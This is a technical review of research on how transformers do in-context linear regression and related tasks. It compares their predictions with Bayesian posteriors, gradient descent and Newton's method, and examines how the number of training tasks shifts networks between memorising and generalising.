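*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares weights and errors using cosine similarity, which is 1 whenever two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Cosine similarity between weights therefore ignores uniform shrinkage, the only difference between ridge regression and least squares when the eigenvalues are equal. A high similarity between errors doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are similar. The first layer of the transformer has an error similarity of 0.95 with one gradient step, but a weight similarity of only 0.07. The errors are probably similar because both predictions are close to zero, which makes both errors close to minus the correct output.

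### Depth, width and noise in linear regression

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on regression tasks with eight weights and 40 examples per prompt. They searched over depths from 1 to 16 layers and hidden sizes (the length of the vector that represents each token) from 16 to 1,024. The best network had 16 layers and a hidden size of 512. On noiseless data, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, normalised by dimension, was less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. One gradient step, one pass of SGD and nearest-neighbour averaging all matched the network's predictions much less closely.

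With fewer than eight examples, the network's predictions followed the smallest-norm solution. The posterior mean and gradient descent from zero both give that solution, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

The experiments with noisy data are more informative. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance and the prior variance, and found that the ridge penalty that best reproduced the network's predictions was always the Bayesian one, the noise variance divided by the prior variance. This rules out gradient descent run to convergence on the plain squared error, but not gradient descent stopped at a well-chosen time, which they didn't compare.

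They then limited the networks' depth, again using noiseless data, and averaged the differences over prompts too short to determine the weights. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step but still matched it poorly. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

The ridge stage differs from the Bayesian predictor, which has no penalty when there is no noise. The best single gradient step also shrinks its estimate, because interference between weights acts like extra noise. A network with a few layers probably can't remove all of that interference either, so some shrinkage would help it too.

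These labels depend on the list of candidates. The list included one step of gradient descent but not two, three or four steps, which would be the natural comparison for networks of two to four layers. Early-stopped gradient descent can be very close to ridge regression, so the ridge label doesn't show that these networks had stopped using gradient steps.

Width also mattered. Predictions came close to ridge regression at a hidden size of about 16 for problems with eight weights and 32 for problems with sixteen. Akyürek and colleagues' construction for ridge regression stores a d × d matrix, where d is the number of weights, so its hidden size grows with d². The trained networks evidently used a more compact method. Fu and colleagues saw a similar threshold with 20 weights, where hidden sizes of 32 and 64 were enough to reproduce least squares but smaller ones were not.

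### A prior with two clusters of tasks

When the prior is Gaussian, ridge regression, early stopping and the Bayesian predictor all shrink the same least-squares solution. Panwar and colleagues chose a prior for which the Bayesian predictor is not linear in the outputs. Each task has ten weights and no noise. The first weight is +3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine are standard Gaussian.

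The Bayesian predictor computes a posterior mean for each cluster and averages the two, weighted by the posterior probability of each cluster. After one example, the posterior mean of the first weight is

$$\mathbb{E}[w_1 \mid x, y] = 3\tanh\!\left(\frac{3\,x_1 y}{r}\right),$$

where r is the sum of the other nine squared inputs. Suppose x₁ = 1, r = 9 and y = 3. The +3 cluster then has posterior probability 0.88, and the posterior mean of the first weight is 2.28. The best estimate that is linear in y would be 1.5. If y were 9, the Bayesian estimate would be 2.99 and the linear one 4.5, which is larger than any possible value of the weight.

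Plain gradient descent gives estimates that are linear in y, so it can't reproduce this curve. A procedure that picks the more likely cluster and then solves the regression can't reproduce it either, because it would return exactly 3.

Panwar and colleagues' 12-layer transformer followed the mixture posterior almost exactly. Its error curve matched that of the exact predictor for prompts from either cluster, and its implied weights were nearly identical to the predictor's at every prompt length. Ten examples fully determine the task, so the agreement on shorter prompts is the stronger evidence. They conclude that the network does not need to identify the cluster before solving the task, because the Bayesian average does both at once.

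This result is stronger evidence for Bayesian prediction than a match on a Gaussian prior. But it comes from a fairly deep network, and the capacity hypothesis is about networks too small to predict this way.

### Preferences over frequencies

Panwar and colleagues also used functions built from sines and cosines to test whether in-context learning favours simple functions. In one experiment, every training function could contain all frequencies from 1 to 10, with standard Gaussian coefficients. After two examples, the transformer's implied function gave all ten frequencies similar weight. In a second experiment, each function had its own maximum frequency, drawn uniformly from 1 to 10. The transformer clearly favoured low frequencies on short prompts and recovered the correct frequencies once it had enough examples.

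The training distribution accounts for the difference. In the second experiment, every function includes frequency 1, but only one in ten includes frequency 10. Before any rescaling of the outputs, the prior variance of a coefficient at frequency n is therefore (11 − n)/10. When Panwar and colleagues shifted the training distribution towards high frequencies instead, the transformer favoured high frequencies.

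Plain gradient descent from zero on these coefficients would have no built-in preference for low frequencies in either experiment. It therefore fits the first result as well as the Bayesian account does, but not the second. Preconditioned gradient descent could produce the second result on short prompts if the network stored the prior variances as step sizes.

### Where the agreement weakens

The two-cluster prior poses a small inference problem. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) reports weaker agreement as the numbers of dimensions and mixture components increase. The exact computation also grows with the number of clusters, because each one generally adds its own regression and likelihood.

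The other main case is Garg and colleagues' transformer for two-layer neural networks, whose error was close to that of a network fitted by gradient descent. Panwar and colleagues cite this result as an apparent deviation from Bayesian prediction, but it is hard to interpret because the comparison lacked the exact posterior, which averages over all two-layer networks that could have produced the examples.

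Any method's expected squared error is the Bayesian predictor's error plus the method's mean squared distance from that predictor. If the transformer and the fitted network have equal errors, they must be equally far from the Bayesian predictor, but that distance could be large or almost zero. They also needn't be close to each other. If their deviations from the Bayesian predictor were unrelated, the mean squared difference between them would be twice their mean squared distance from it. Garg's result is therefore compatible with a transformer that imitates gradient descent and with one that is nearly Bayesian on tasks where gradient descent happens to do well.

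### Exact posteriors on discrete sequences

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) designed tasks with too many possible versions for a network to memorise. They measured the gap between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact posterior prediction. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, expressed here in bits. A uniform choice among 20 symbols has 4.32 bits of entropy, and one between two symbols has 1 bit.

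In the first task, a hidden one-to-one code maps 20 inputs to 20 outputs. The network sees input–output pairs one at a time, and the correct prediction for a new input is uniform over the outputs not yet used. A six-layer transformer's predictions were off by 0.003 bits on average.

The second task uses a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state jumps at random among five values and emits one of five symbols at each step. The start of each sequence encodes the jump and emission probabilities, so the network only has to infer the current state. The exact algorithm keeps a probability for each state. At every step it applies the jump probabilities, multiplies by the likelihood of the new symbol and rescales the results to sum to one. A nine-layer transformer matched the exact entropy to within 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and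 0.029 bits at 50.

Multiplying by the likelihood and rescaling is a mirror descent step, as in the earlier problem with a finite list of tasks, but applying the jump probabilities isn't a gradient step on the likelihood. A transformer that tracks this posterior therefore does more than gradient descent on the observations, although its internal computation may not follow these steps.

Equal entropy doesn't guarantee equal predictions, because a confident wrong answer has the same entropy as a confident right one, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions. For the hidden Markov task, they report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest gap in probability that two distributions assign to any event) of 0.018. These averages can't both be right. For that divergence, Pinsker's inequality allows a distance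 of at most 0.0074, or 0.015 under a convention that doubles the distance. Either reported figure, if correct, would still mean close agreement.

They also compared transformers and Mamba with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have neither attention nor recurrence. In a third task, associative recall, the model receives pairs of symbols, then is given one symbol and must produce its partner.

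| Architecture | Code task, error in bits | Hidden Markov task, error in bits | Associative recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern by what each task requires. The code task only needs a growing record of used outputs, which an LSTM can keep. The hidden Markov task needs beliefs that change between observations, and associative recall needs the network to look up an earlier item by its content. The LSTM failed at both the hidden Markov task and associative recall, performing at chance on the latter. Its versions for the first two tasks had more parameters than the transformers, so parameter count alone doesn't determine capacity here.

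Unlike the large gaps in the table, Mamba's twofold lead over the transformer on the hidden Markov task is unconvincing. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the tuned transformer of nearly the same size, so differences in set-up evidently matter far more than that factor of two.

None of these comparisons includes gradient descent, though it would have been easy to include in a fourth task, regression with three weights and six noisy examples. In that task, a four-layer transformer's predictions diverged from the exact prediction by 0.034 nats, compared with 0.22 for an MLP.

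### Methods that give the same predictions

A match with the posterior mean doesn't show how a network computes it, because many algorithms reach the same answer. For noiseless regression, these include gradient descent started from zero, direct matrix inversion and the iterative Newton method.

Iterative Newton builds up an approximation M to the inverse of S = XᵀX by repeating

$$M_{\text{new}} = 2M - MSM,$$

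and it uses MXᵀy as the weight vector. In a direction with eigenvalue s, the share of the least-squares solution that remains unfitted is 1 − sM, and each iteration squares it. If M starts as η times the identity matrix, the unfitted share after k iterations is

$$(1-\eta s)^{2^k}.$$

Plain gradient descent with step size η leaves exactly this share after 2ᵏ steps. Newton's method follows the same sequence of weight vectors but skips most of them. The table shows the shallow direction (eigenvalue 1) when the eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and η = 1/4. The steep direction (eigenvalue 4) is exact after one gradient step.

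| Newton iterations | Share still unfitted | Gradient steps with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.563 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.316 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 16 |

The same holds for noisy data. With S + λI in place of S, the Newton iteration gives the weights that gradient descent reaches on the ridge loss after 2ᵏ steps, and both methods converge to the posterior mean. We can therefore tell which method a network used from the number of layers it needed to converge, but not from its final prediction.

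Intermediate quantities may also help identify a transformer's algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues trained small probe networks to read these quantities from a transformer's hidden states, on tasks with four weights. The probes could recover Xᵀy from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. But gradient descent, ridge regression and Newton's method all use Xᵀy to compute the weights, so this order doesn't distinguish between them.

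Testing beyond the training range can also reveal differences between networks that perform similarly within it. Agarwal and colleagues trained a second transformer on the hidden Markov task with attention switched off in the top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 steps but rose to 1.79 bits at 50 steps, about 60 times the full transformer's error at that length.

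### Second-order methods against gradient descent

Fu and colleagues compared a transformer's layers with the steps of Newton's method and gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless regression with 20 weights and up to 40 examples. They then froze it and fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get a prediction from each one. For each prediction, they searched for the number of Newton iterations or gradient steps whose result matched it best.

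The best match was 2 Newton iterations at layer 3, 5 at layer 4, 8 at layer 5, about 10 at layer 6 and 14 at layer 7. A middle layer thus makes about as much progress as three Newton iterations. The best-matching number of gradient steps rose from about 50 at layer 6 to about 200 at layer 7 and at least several hundred at layer 9. Given the identity above, we expect this exponential pattern in any method that keeps pace with Newton's method.

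By the last layer, both methods had nearly converged, and the similarities were 0.994 for Newton and 0.987 for gradient descent. These final values barely distinguish the two methods, but the progress from layer to layer is strong evidence against the hypothesis that each layer performs one plain gradient step.

The evidence for a particular alternative is weaker. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can perform k Newton iterations. With this construction, twelve layers would allow only four iterations, but the trained network's final prediction matched about 21, so it must work differently. They claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from successive gradients, also matched the network's layer-by-layer progress.

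Conjugate gradient is harder to rule out. It needs only gradients, yet in exact arithmetic it solves a regression with 20 weights in at most 20 steps. Fu and colleagues report that it converges more slowly than the transformer, but in their comparison it is still improving between steps 20 and 40. Only rounding error or their implementation can explain that, so the comparison is not good evidence against the method.

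Another test used inputs with variance 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, with the directions redrawn for every prompt. The transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Part of that gap comes from the fixed step size. With unlimited examples, the input covariance would have only two distinct eigenvalues, and two gradient steps of different sizes would solve the problem exactly. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the eigenvalues are spread out, so two steps aren't enough, but a gradient method with adjustable step sizes could still use fewer than 2,000.

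*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for the Newton-like behaviour. Fu and colleagues describe the algorithm it identifies as a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and reaches second-order speed, and they count it as support for their own claim. The curvature correction of von Oswald and colleagues shows how such a variant can work. It changes each eigenvalue s to s(1 − γs)², where γ is a learned constant. If the eigenvalues are 4, 3, 2 and 1, one layer with γ = 0.1 followed by one with γ = 0.3 brings all four to between 0.46 and 0.49. A single gradient step can then leave less than 3% of the solution unfitted in every direction, whereas three plain gradient steps leave at least 6.7% in some direction, whatever their sizes.

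The choice between calling this gradient descent and calling it a second-order method is partly a matter of naming. But the difference matters for Panwar and colleagues' hypothesis, because here three layers come closer to the Bayesian answer when at least one of them does something other than a plain gradient step.

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the constructions in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, which shows that two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton iteration for matrix inversion. With added feed-forward layers, transformers can also approximate second-order methods for logistic regression, and the number of extra layers grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. These results concern what transformers can represent and don't establish what they learn in training.

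### Does limited capacity lead to gradient descent?

The experiments support the idea that capacity limits how closely a network can approximate the Bayesian predictor. In Akyürek and colleagues' regression tasks, adding layers or hidden units moved the predictions towards the exact posterior mean. The evidence that the smaller networks use gradient descent is much weaker. It comes mainly from the one-layer networks, where a single gradient step fit best among the few algorithms compared but still fit poorly. The proofs about one layer don't predict a perfect fit for these networks, because they also had softmax attention and feed-forward layers, which allow other functions.

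Fu and colleagues' result doesn't refute the hypothesis either, at least for shallow networks. The first three layers of a 12-layer transformer need not compute what a three-layer transformer would. The training loss depends only on the final prediction, so early layers can prepare information that becomes useful later. In their network, the implied weights after the first two layers had almost no relation to those of any method they tested. A two-layer network must make its prediction after the second layer, so it can't use both layers only for preparation.

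Their LSTM results give the hypothesis some support. An LSTM reads the examples in order and compresses them into a fixed-size state. Its errors were most similar to those of online gradient descent (0.954, against 0.920 for Newton's method), and it fitted recent examples better than older ones. Online gradient descent doesn't need to store the d × d matrix that the exact online update requires, so it suits a network with limited memory. But the margin is small, and high error similarity can be misleading.

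A sharper test would train shallow networks on a prior for which the Bayesian predictor and gradient descent give clearly different estimates. The depth experiments used Gaussian priors, where the candidate predictors differ only in how much they shrink their estimates, and the main two-cluster experiment used 12 layers. On the two-cluster prior, a one-layer or two-layer network that approximates Bayesian inference by plain gradient descent should give estimates that are linear in y, near 1.5 in the example above rather than 2.28. The exact answer after one example requires only a product, a division and a tanh, which feed-forward layers might well approximate. A shallow network that gave an estimate near 2.28 would be using its limited capacity to compute something more accurate than a gradient step.

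## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

In most of the regression experiments so far, every training sequence had a newly drawn weight vector, so the network had no fixed list of tasks to memorise. Experimenters can instead draw M weight vectors before training and build every sequence from one of them, with new inputs and noise each time. The prior over tasks then covers only those M vectors, so a network that minimised its training loss would give every other weight vector zero probability, however well it fitted the prompt's examples. Gradient descent on the prompt's examples uses no list of tasks, so it would work just as well on a new task. By varying M, researchers can test whether a trained network's predictions are limited to its training tasks or generalise to new ones.

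### Two predictors for one prompt

If the M tasks are equally likely and the noise has variance σ², Bayes' rule weights each task by how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|y-Xw_m\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\|y-Xw_k\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)}.$$

Raventós and colleagues call this discrete-prior predictor dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. They compare it to ridge regression with a penalty of σ², which gives the posterior mean under a standard Gaussian prior.

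In this example, the noise variance is 0.25 and the training tasks are (2, 0) and (0, 2). A prompt has two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each output is a noisy measurement of one weight. The table shows the estimates for one of these training tasks and for a new task halfway between them.

| True task | Outputs | Discrete-prior estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), in training | 2.2 and −0.2 | (2.00, 0.00) | (1.76, −0.16) |
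| (1.4, 1.4), new | 1.6 and 1.2 | (1.92, 0.08) | (1.28, 0.96) |

On the old task, the discrete-prior predictor is almost exactly right, while ridge regression has a squared error of 0.08. On the new task, a little noise causes the discrete-prior predictor to put 96% of its probability on (2, 0), and its squared error is 2.02, compared with 0.21 for ridge regression. With more examples, ridge regression converges to the true task, but the discrete-prior predictor doesn't improve. The new task is equally far from both training tasks, so noise determines which of them fits better, and the predictor usually ends up with nearly all its probability on one of them.

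The two predictors also need very different amounts of computation. With 32,768 tasks of eight weights each and a prompt of 16 examples, comparing every task with every example takes about 4.2 million multiplications. One gradient step on the squared error takes 256, and solving the ridge problem exactly takes fewer than 2,000. If limited capacity pushes networks towards approximations that need less computation, we would expect a network of fixed size to stop using the discrete prior once M is large enough.

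### The task diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on problems with eight weights, up to 16 examples and a noise variance of 0.25. Each network saw 128 million sequences, whatever the value of M. They then tested each network on its training tasks and on new tasks drawn from the full Gaussian distribution.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched the discrete-prior predictor's. The network was nearly optimal on the training tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, it did worse than the discrete-prior predictor on those tasks but much better on new ones. By 2¹⁵ (32,768) training tasks, it was about as good as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks, like the one in the table.

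To test whether the networks just needed more training, Raventós and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of sequences per task. We would expect this to make a network more like the discrete-prior predictor, because that predictor has the lowest training loss. It did so below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Above the threshold, more data made the network's predictions more like those of ridge regression, on both old and new tasks.

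The two predictors converge as M grows, but this doesn't explain the change, because the discrete-prior predictor was still much worse on new tasks at the threshold. In another experiment with about a million training tasks, the discrete-prior predictor moved away from ridge regression as the number of weights rose from 8 to 32, while the transformer stayed close to ridge throughout. The threshold only doubled each time the number of weights doubled.

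Raventós and colleagues also modeled a network that had stored the training tasks imprecisely, by replacing each point in the discrete prior with a small Gaussian. They chose the Gaussian's width to give the best performance on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed predictions based on this blurred prior, so imprecise storage alone does not explain its performance.

Another version of the experiment drew the weights from a Laplace distribution. Above the threshold, the network again learned the best estimator for the distribution behind the training tasks. That estimator isn't linear in the outputs, so the network had learned the shape of the prior from a finite sample of tasks, rather than a generic least-squares method.

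The threshold depended partly on model size, as expected. A four-layer network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. So a larger network can keep to the discrete prior for a larger number of tasks. But capacity can't be the only cause, because widening the eight-layer network made no difference over the range tested, and weight decay lowered that network's threshold without changing the network's size.

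### Generalising, then memorising

Panwar and colleagues replicated the experiment with eight weights and 15 examples. By the end of training, networks with up to 2⁶ tasks agreed with the discrete-prior predictor, and networks with 2¹² or more agreed with ridge regression. Those in between agreed with neither. (The figure of 2¹² is lower than the threshold of Raventós and colleagues because it marks where the final predictions match ridge regression, not where extra data starts to have the opposite effect.)

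For networks in the middle range, trained on 2⁷ to 2¹¹ tasks, the loss on new tasks fell early in training until it equalled the loss on the training tasks. At that point, the networks' predictions agreed with those of ridge regression. The loss on new tasks then rose again as the networks specialised in the training tasks, which Panwar and colleagues call forgetting. Networks trained on 2⁴ to 2⁶ tasks generalised somewhat but showed no forgetting, and those trained on fewer tasks did not generalise at all.

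Raventós and colleagues measured how long their four-layer networks trained before reaching the turning point, where they came closest to ridge regression. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, this time grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled it. With more tasks than that, the networks kept approaching ridge regression throughout training, even in runs four times as long. This departs from the earlier trend, which the turning point should have continued to follow if adding tasks only delayed it.

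### Unseen families of functions

In regression with M weight vectors, the network repeatedly sees the same M functions. Panwar and colleagues also trained networks on functions that never repeat but reuse the same sets of terms. Each function is a weighted sum of 10 of the 55 terms described earlier, where each term is a product of two inputs, such as x₁x₂ or x₃². They fixed K sets of 10 terms before training, then drew new Gaussian weights for every sequence. They tested the network on sets that never occurred in training.

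When K was small, the networks did badly on unseen sets. As K rose to 5,000, their performance approached that of least squares on all 55 products and eventually that of the lasso, which exploits the zero weights of most products. They also came to behave like the network trained on all possible sets, which stands in for the Bayesian predictor, although 5,000 is fewer than one in five million of those sets.

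The trade-off was a higher loss on familiar sets, until the losses on familiar and new sets were almost identical. Linear regression shows the same trade-off, but here the general solution is harder to explain as plain gradient descent. Minimizing the squared error on all 55 products by gradient descent gives the least-squares answer, which needs 55 examples to determine a function, whereas the networks with the most varied training needed fewer.

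### Why training might find the general solution first

Training may pass through ridge regression before reaching the lower loss that memorising gives partly because regression is useful more often. A procedure for regression lowers the loss on every sequence, so every sequence helps to train it. A stored weight vector helps only on sequences from its own task, which make up one in 1,024 of the total when M = 1,024. Once the network can do regression, most of the loss it can still remove comes from not having memorised the tasks, so further updates push it towards memorising them. With very many tasks, that push is weak because memorising them would gain little.

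Panwar and colleagues suggested that the early generalisation reflects a bias towards simple solutions. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, combined this with the pull of the lower loss. They borrowed a result from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian inference in models where many weight settings compute the same function. For n training samples, the score of a solution with loss ℓ and complexity c is approximately

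$$n\,\ell + c\,\log n,$$

and the posterior over the network's weights concentrates on the solution with the lowest score. The simple solution wins at first because log n matters more when n is small, but n eventually outgrows it. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises the complexity by 20, the switch comes at about 19,800 samples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, the switch comes at about 248,000.

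Complexity here means the local learning coefficient, a kind of effective parameter count. Carroll and colleagues estimated it by moving a trained network's weights slightly and measuring how much the loss rose. In their two-layer transformers, networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up near the discrete-prior predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended up near ridge regression. The complexity of the memorising networks increased with the number of tasks and began to exceed that of the ridge solution at about the number of tasks where the detour through ridge regression first appeared, as the explanation requires. But their complexity stopped increasing beyond 32 tasks, when it should have kept increasing if the networks had fully memorised the longer lists.

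The formula describes a Bayesian posterior over weights, but the networks were trained by a gradient method. Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions and leave open what the corresponding rule for ordinary training would be.

### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian, because the network doesn't minimise its training loss and its predictions depart from the posterior whose prior is the set of tasks it saw. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that the useful question is which assumptions make a network Bayesian. Ridge regression gives the exact posterior mean when the prior is the distribution from which the experimenter drew the training tasks.

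They agree about the predictions and disagree only about which prior should count. Calling a predictor Bayesian under some prior means little if we choose the prior afterwards, since even early-stopped gradient descent would qualify. The match with a smoother prior is informative here because the prior was fixed in advance, and the Laplace result shows that the network's implied prior changes when the true one does.

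A Gaussian prior also seems reasonable for anyone who has seen only the training tasks. A statistician shown 32,768 weight vectors that look like draws from a Gaussian would be unlikely to conclude that no others exist. But allowing for others doesn't lower the training loss, because every training sequence uses one of those 32,768 vectors. The proof that the Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest loss therefore can't explain why networks above the threshold generalise. The explanation has to come from what the network can represent or how it learns.

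### Fit against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues try to predict the whole shift quantitatively. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors, one with the discrete prior and one with the smooth prior. The weights come from a second layer of Bayesian inference, in which the two predictors are competing hypotheses about the training data. After t training steps, the log odds are

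$$\log\frac{p_{\text{disc}}}{p_{\text{smooth}}} = \gamma\, t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_{\text{disc}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{smooth}}^{\beta}\big).$$

ΔL is how much lower the discrete-prior predictor's loss is on the training data. K is a predictor's complexity, estimated as the compressed size of its code and data. The discrete-prior predictor includes the list of tasks, so its complexity grows with M. The exponent 1 − α reflects the observation that networks learn less from each additional step, and β sets how much weight complexity gets. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to a trained network's predictions.

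The second term dominates at the start of training, which favours the smooth prior. The first grows until the discrete prior takes over. If α were 1/2, halving the loss advantage would make the crossover four times as late, and so would doubling the complexity term. More tasks shrink the first and enlarge the second, so the model implies that the time to memorise grows faster than M. (The exponent of 0.47 found by Raventós and colleagues measures something earlier, the moment when a network begins to leave ridge regression.)

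Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on linear regression, on a classification problem and on predicting draws from an urn whose mix of colours is unknown. They fitted only three constants to networks from 11 training runs, and the model predicted the outputs of other networks well. In regression it explained 97% of the variance on average. The inferred odds also matched where each network stood between the two predictors, with correlations of 0.98 or more. In the urn problem, the time to memorise did grow faster than the number of tasks, though the last two networks memorised more slowly than predicted. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β, so complexity counted less against memorising. This is consistent with Raventós and colleagues, who found higher thresholds when they enlarged their small network.

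The model is hardest to reconcile with experiments above the threshold. As long as memorising lowers the loss at all, the first term keeps growing, so the discrete prior must eventually dominate. Carroll and colleagues note that their own account implies the same, yet their networks trained on many tasks never moved away from ridge regression. Possible reasons they list are limited capacity, too little training, and networks losing the ability to learn late in training. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the crossover can take arbitrarily long when the two predictors are nearly the same. They also report that in the urn problem, networks trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorisation, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues claimed for regression.

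Both observations could be right, because longer training makes a network's calculations more accurate in general, which brings it closer to ridge regression, and a small memorised component could grow at the same time. But if the crossover can always come after the experiment ends, finding networks that never memorise can't refute the model.

Another problem is that the model's two weights depend on training and stay the same for every prompt, whereas Bayes' rule would revise them as examples arrive. In the table above, the outputs from the new task are 1.9 times as probable under the smooth prior as under the discrete one, and those from the old task are 15 times as probable under the discrete prior. A Bayesian who was unsure which prior was right would therefore lean towards ridge regression on the new task and towards the stored tasks on the old one. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and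 tested their model on sequences from the training tasks. They name new tasks as an important extension, and this difference should matter most there.

### One layer of linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) analyse a simpler network in *Asymptotic Theory of In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*. According to Wurgaft and colleagues' summary, the network's solution undergoes a second-order phase transition as task diversity changes, in which its behaviour changes continuously but the rate of change jumps.

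We can see how such a jump arises from the single preconditioned gradient step discussed earlier. The step's expected loss depends on the training tasks only through their average squares and products, so it can't make use of a list of individual tasks. For inputs of unit variance, let c be the average squared weight of the training tasks along a principal direction, C the sum of c over all directions, v the noise variance and n the number of examples. The best step size in that direction is

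$$\frac{c}{(n+1)\,c + C + v}.$$

With fewer training tasks than weights (M < d), some directions have c = 0, and the step never moves along them. Along all the other directions, the step recovers the weights completely if the prompt is long enough. The error per weight on a new Gaussian task therefore falls linearly from 1 with no training tasks to 0 at M = d, and stays at 0 for larger M.

With eight weights, this layer needs eight training tasks to solve new ones, given unlimited training data and very long prompts. Wu and colleagues bound the number of tasks needed in the more realistic case of limited data. The eight-layer transformer of Raventós and colleagues needed thousands of tasks. A gradient step generalises from few tasks because it can't store them, as the limited-capacity hypothesis of Panwar and colleagues predicts. A deeper network can store them, so something other than limited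 capacity has to keep it from doing so.

### Several algorithms in one network

Two predictors are enough for regression, but other problems have more candidates. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained networks on a finite set of Markov chains and identified four predictors. Each either retrieves a stored chain or estimates a new one, using the frequencies of either single symbols or pairs. The paper describes the network's output as a mixture of the four, fitting the weights separately for each number of tasks and each stage of training. This describes the competition in detail but can't predict the network's behavior in conditions that haven't been fitted. Wurgaft and colleagues wanted to make such predictions possible.

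A fitted mixture also doesn't show that the network contains separate algorithms. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for them inside the network in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They defined a task vector as the average internal state that a task produces after a long prompt, minus the average over all tasks. In small networks trained on three tasks, the internal state was close to a weighted average of the three task vectors, and the weights tracked the exact posterior probabilities as the prompt grew. When Yan and colleagues changed these weights, the outputs moved towards the corresponding mixture of tasks, which shows that the networks were using the weights to make their predictions.

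To study new tasks, Yan and colleagues gave three tasks 90% of the training sequences and split the rest among rare tasks, which numbered up to thousands. When there were many rare tasks, the network represented new tasks in directions almost perpendicular to the task vectors of the three common tasks. The researchers then suppressed each set of directions in turn. The table shows what percentage of the benefit of in-context learning this removed. A value above 100 means the network did worse than with no in-context learning.

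| Problem | Task vectors suppressed: frequent tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | Other directions suppressed: frequent tasks | Other directions suppressed: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased dice | 211 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Markov chains | 132 | 13 | 2 | 100 |
| Linear regression | 84 | −1 | 3 | 85 |

Yan and colleagues searched for the second set of directions by looking for damage to the rare tasks, so a large effect on new tasks isn't surprising. More surprisingly, the frequent tasks were almost unaffected. This is good evidence that the same network can hold a Bayesian predictor for familiar tasks and a separate method for new ones. The directions for new tasks encode statistics of the prompt, such as the ridge solution in regression, but the experiment doesn't show whether the network obtains that solution by gradient steps.

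These networks resembled the discrete-prior predictor early in training and the general one later, the reverse of the order Panwar and colleagues saw. The uneven mix of tasks probably explains this, because each frequent task accounts for 30% of the sequences and three tasks are quick to memorise.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether capacity causes the shift to the general method. Making the network 16 times wider or training it longer only delayed the shift. When they added tasks but kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. They conclude that the amount of data per task, not the network's capacity, drives the shift. This seems to conflict with Raventós and colleagues' finding that extra data per task made networks above the threshold more like ridge regression, but they increased the data only fourfold. Their network still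 followed the discrete prior at 2⁶ tasks, and matching that number of sequences per task at 2¹⁵ tasks would take 512 times as much data.

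## Whether training the weights samples from a posterior

Many weight settings can fit the same training data, and the one a network reaches depends on its random starting weights and the random batches of data it sees. Mingard and colleagues argue that the function the trained network computes is close to a random draw from a Bayesian posterior over the functions it could compute. Panwar and colleagues cite that result to support their hypothesis about prompts.

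### An exact sample from a random start

For a linear model with noiseless data, the argument holds exactly. Suppose there are fewer examples than weights and the weights have independent standard Gaussian priors. If the starting weights w₀ are drawn from this prior and gradient descent runs on the squared error until it reaches zero, the final weights are an exact sample from the posterior. Alexander Matthews and colleagues presented this method, which they call sample-then-optimize, at the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017).

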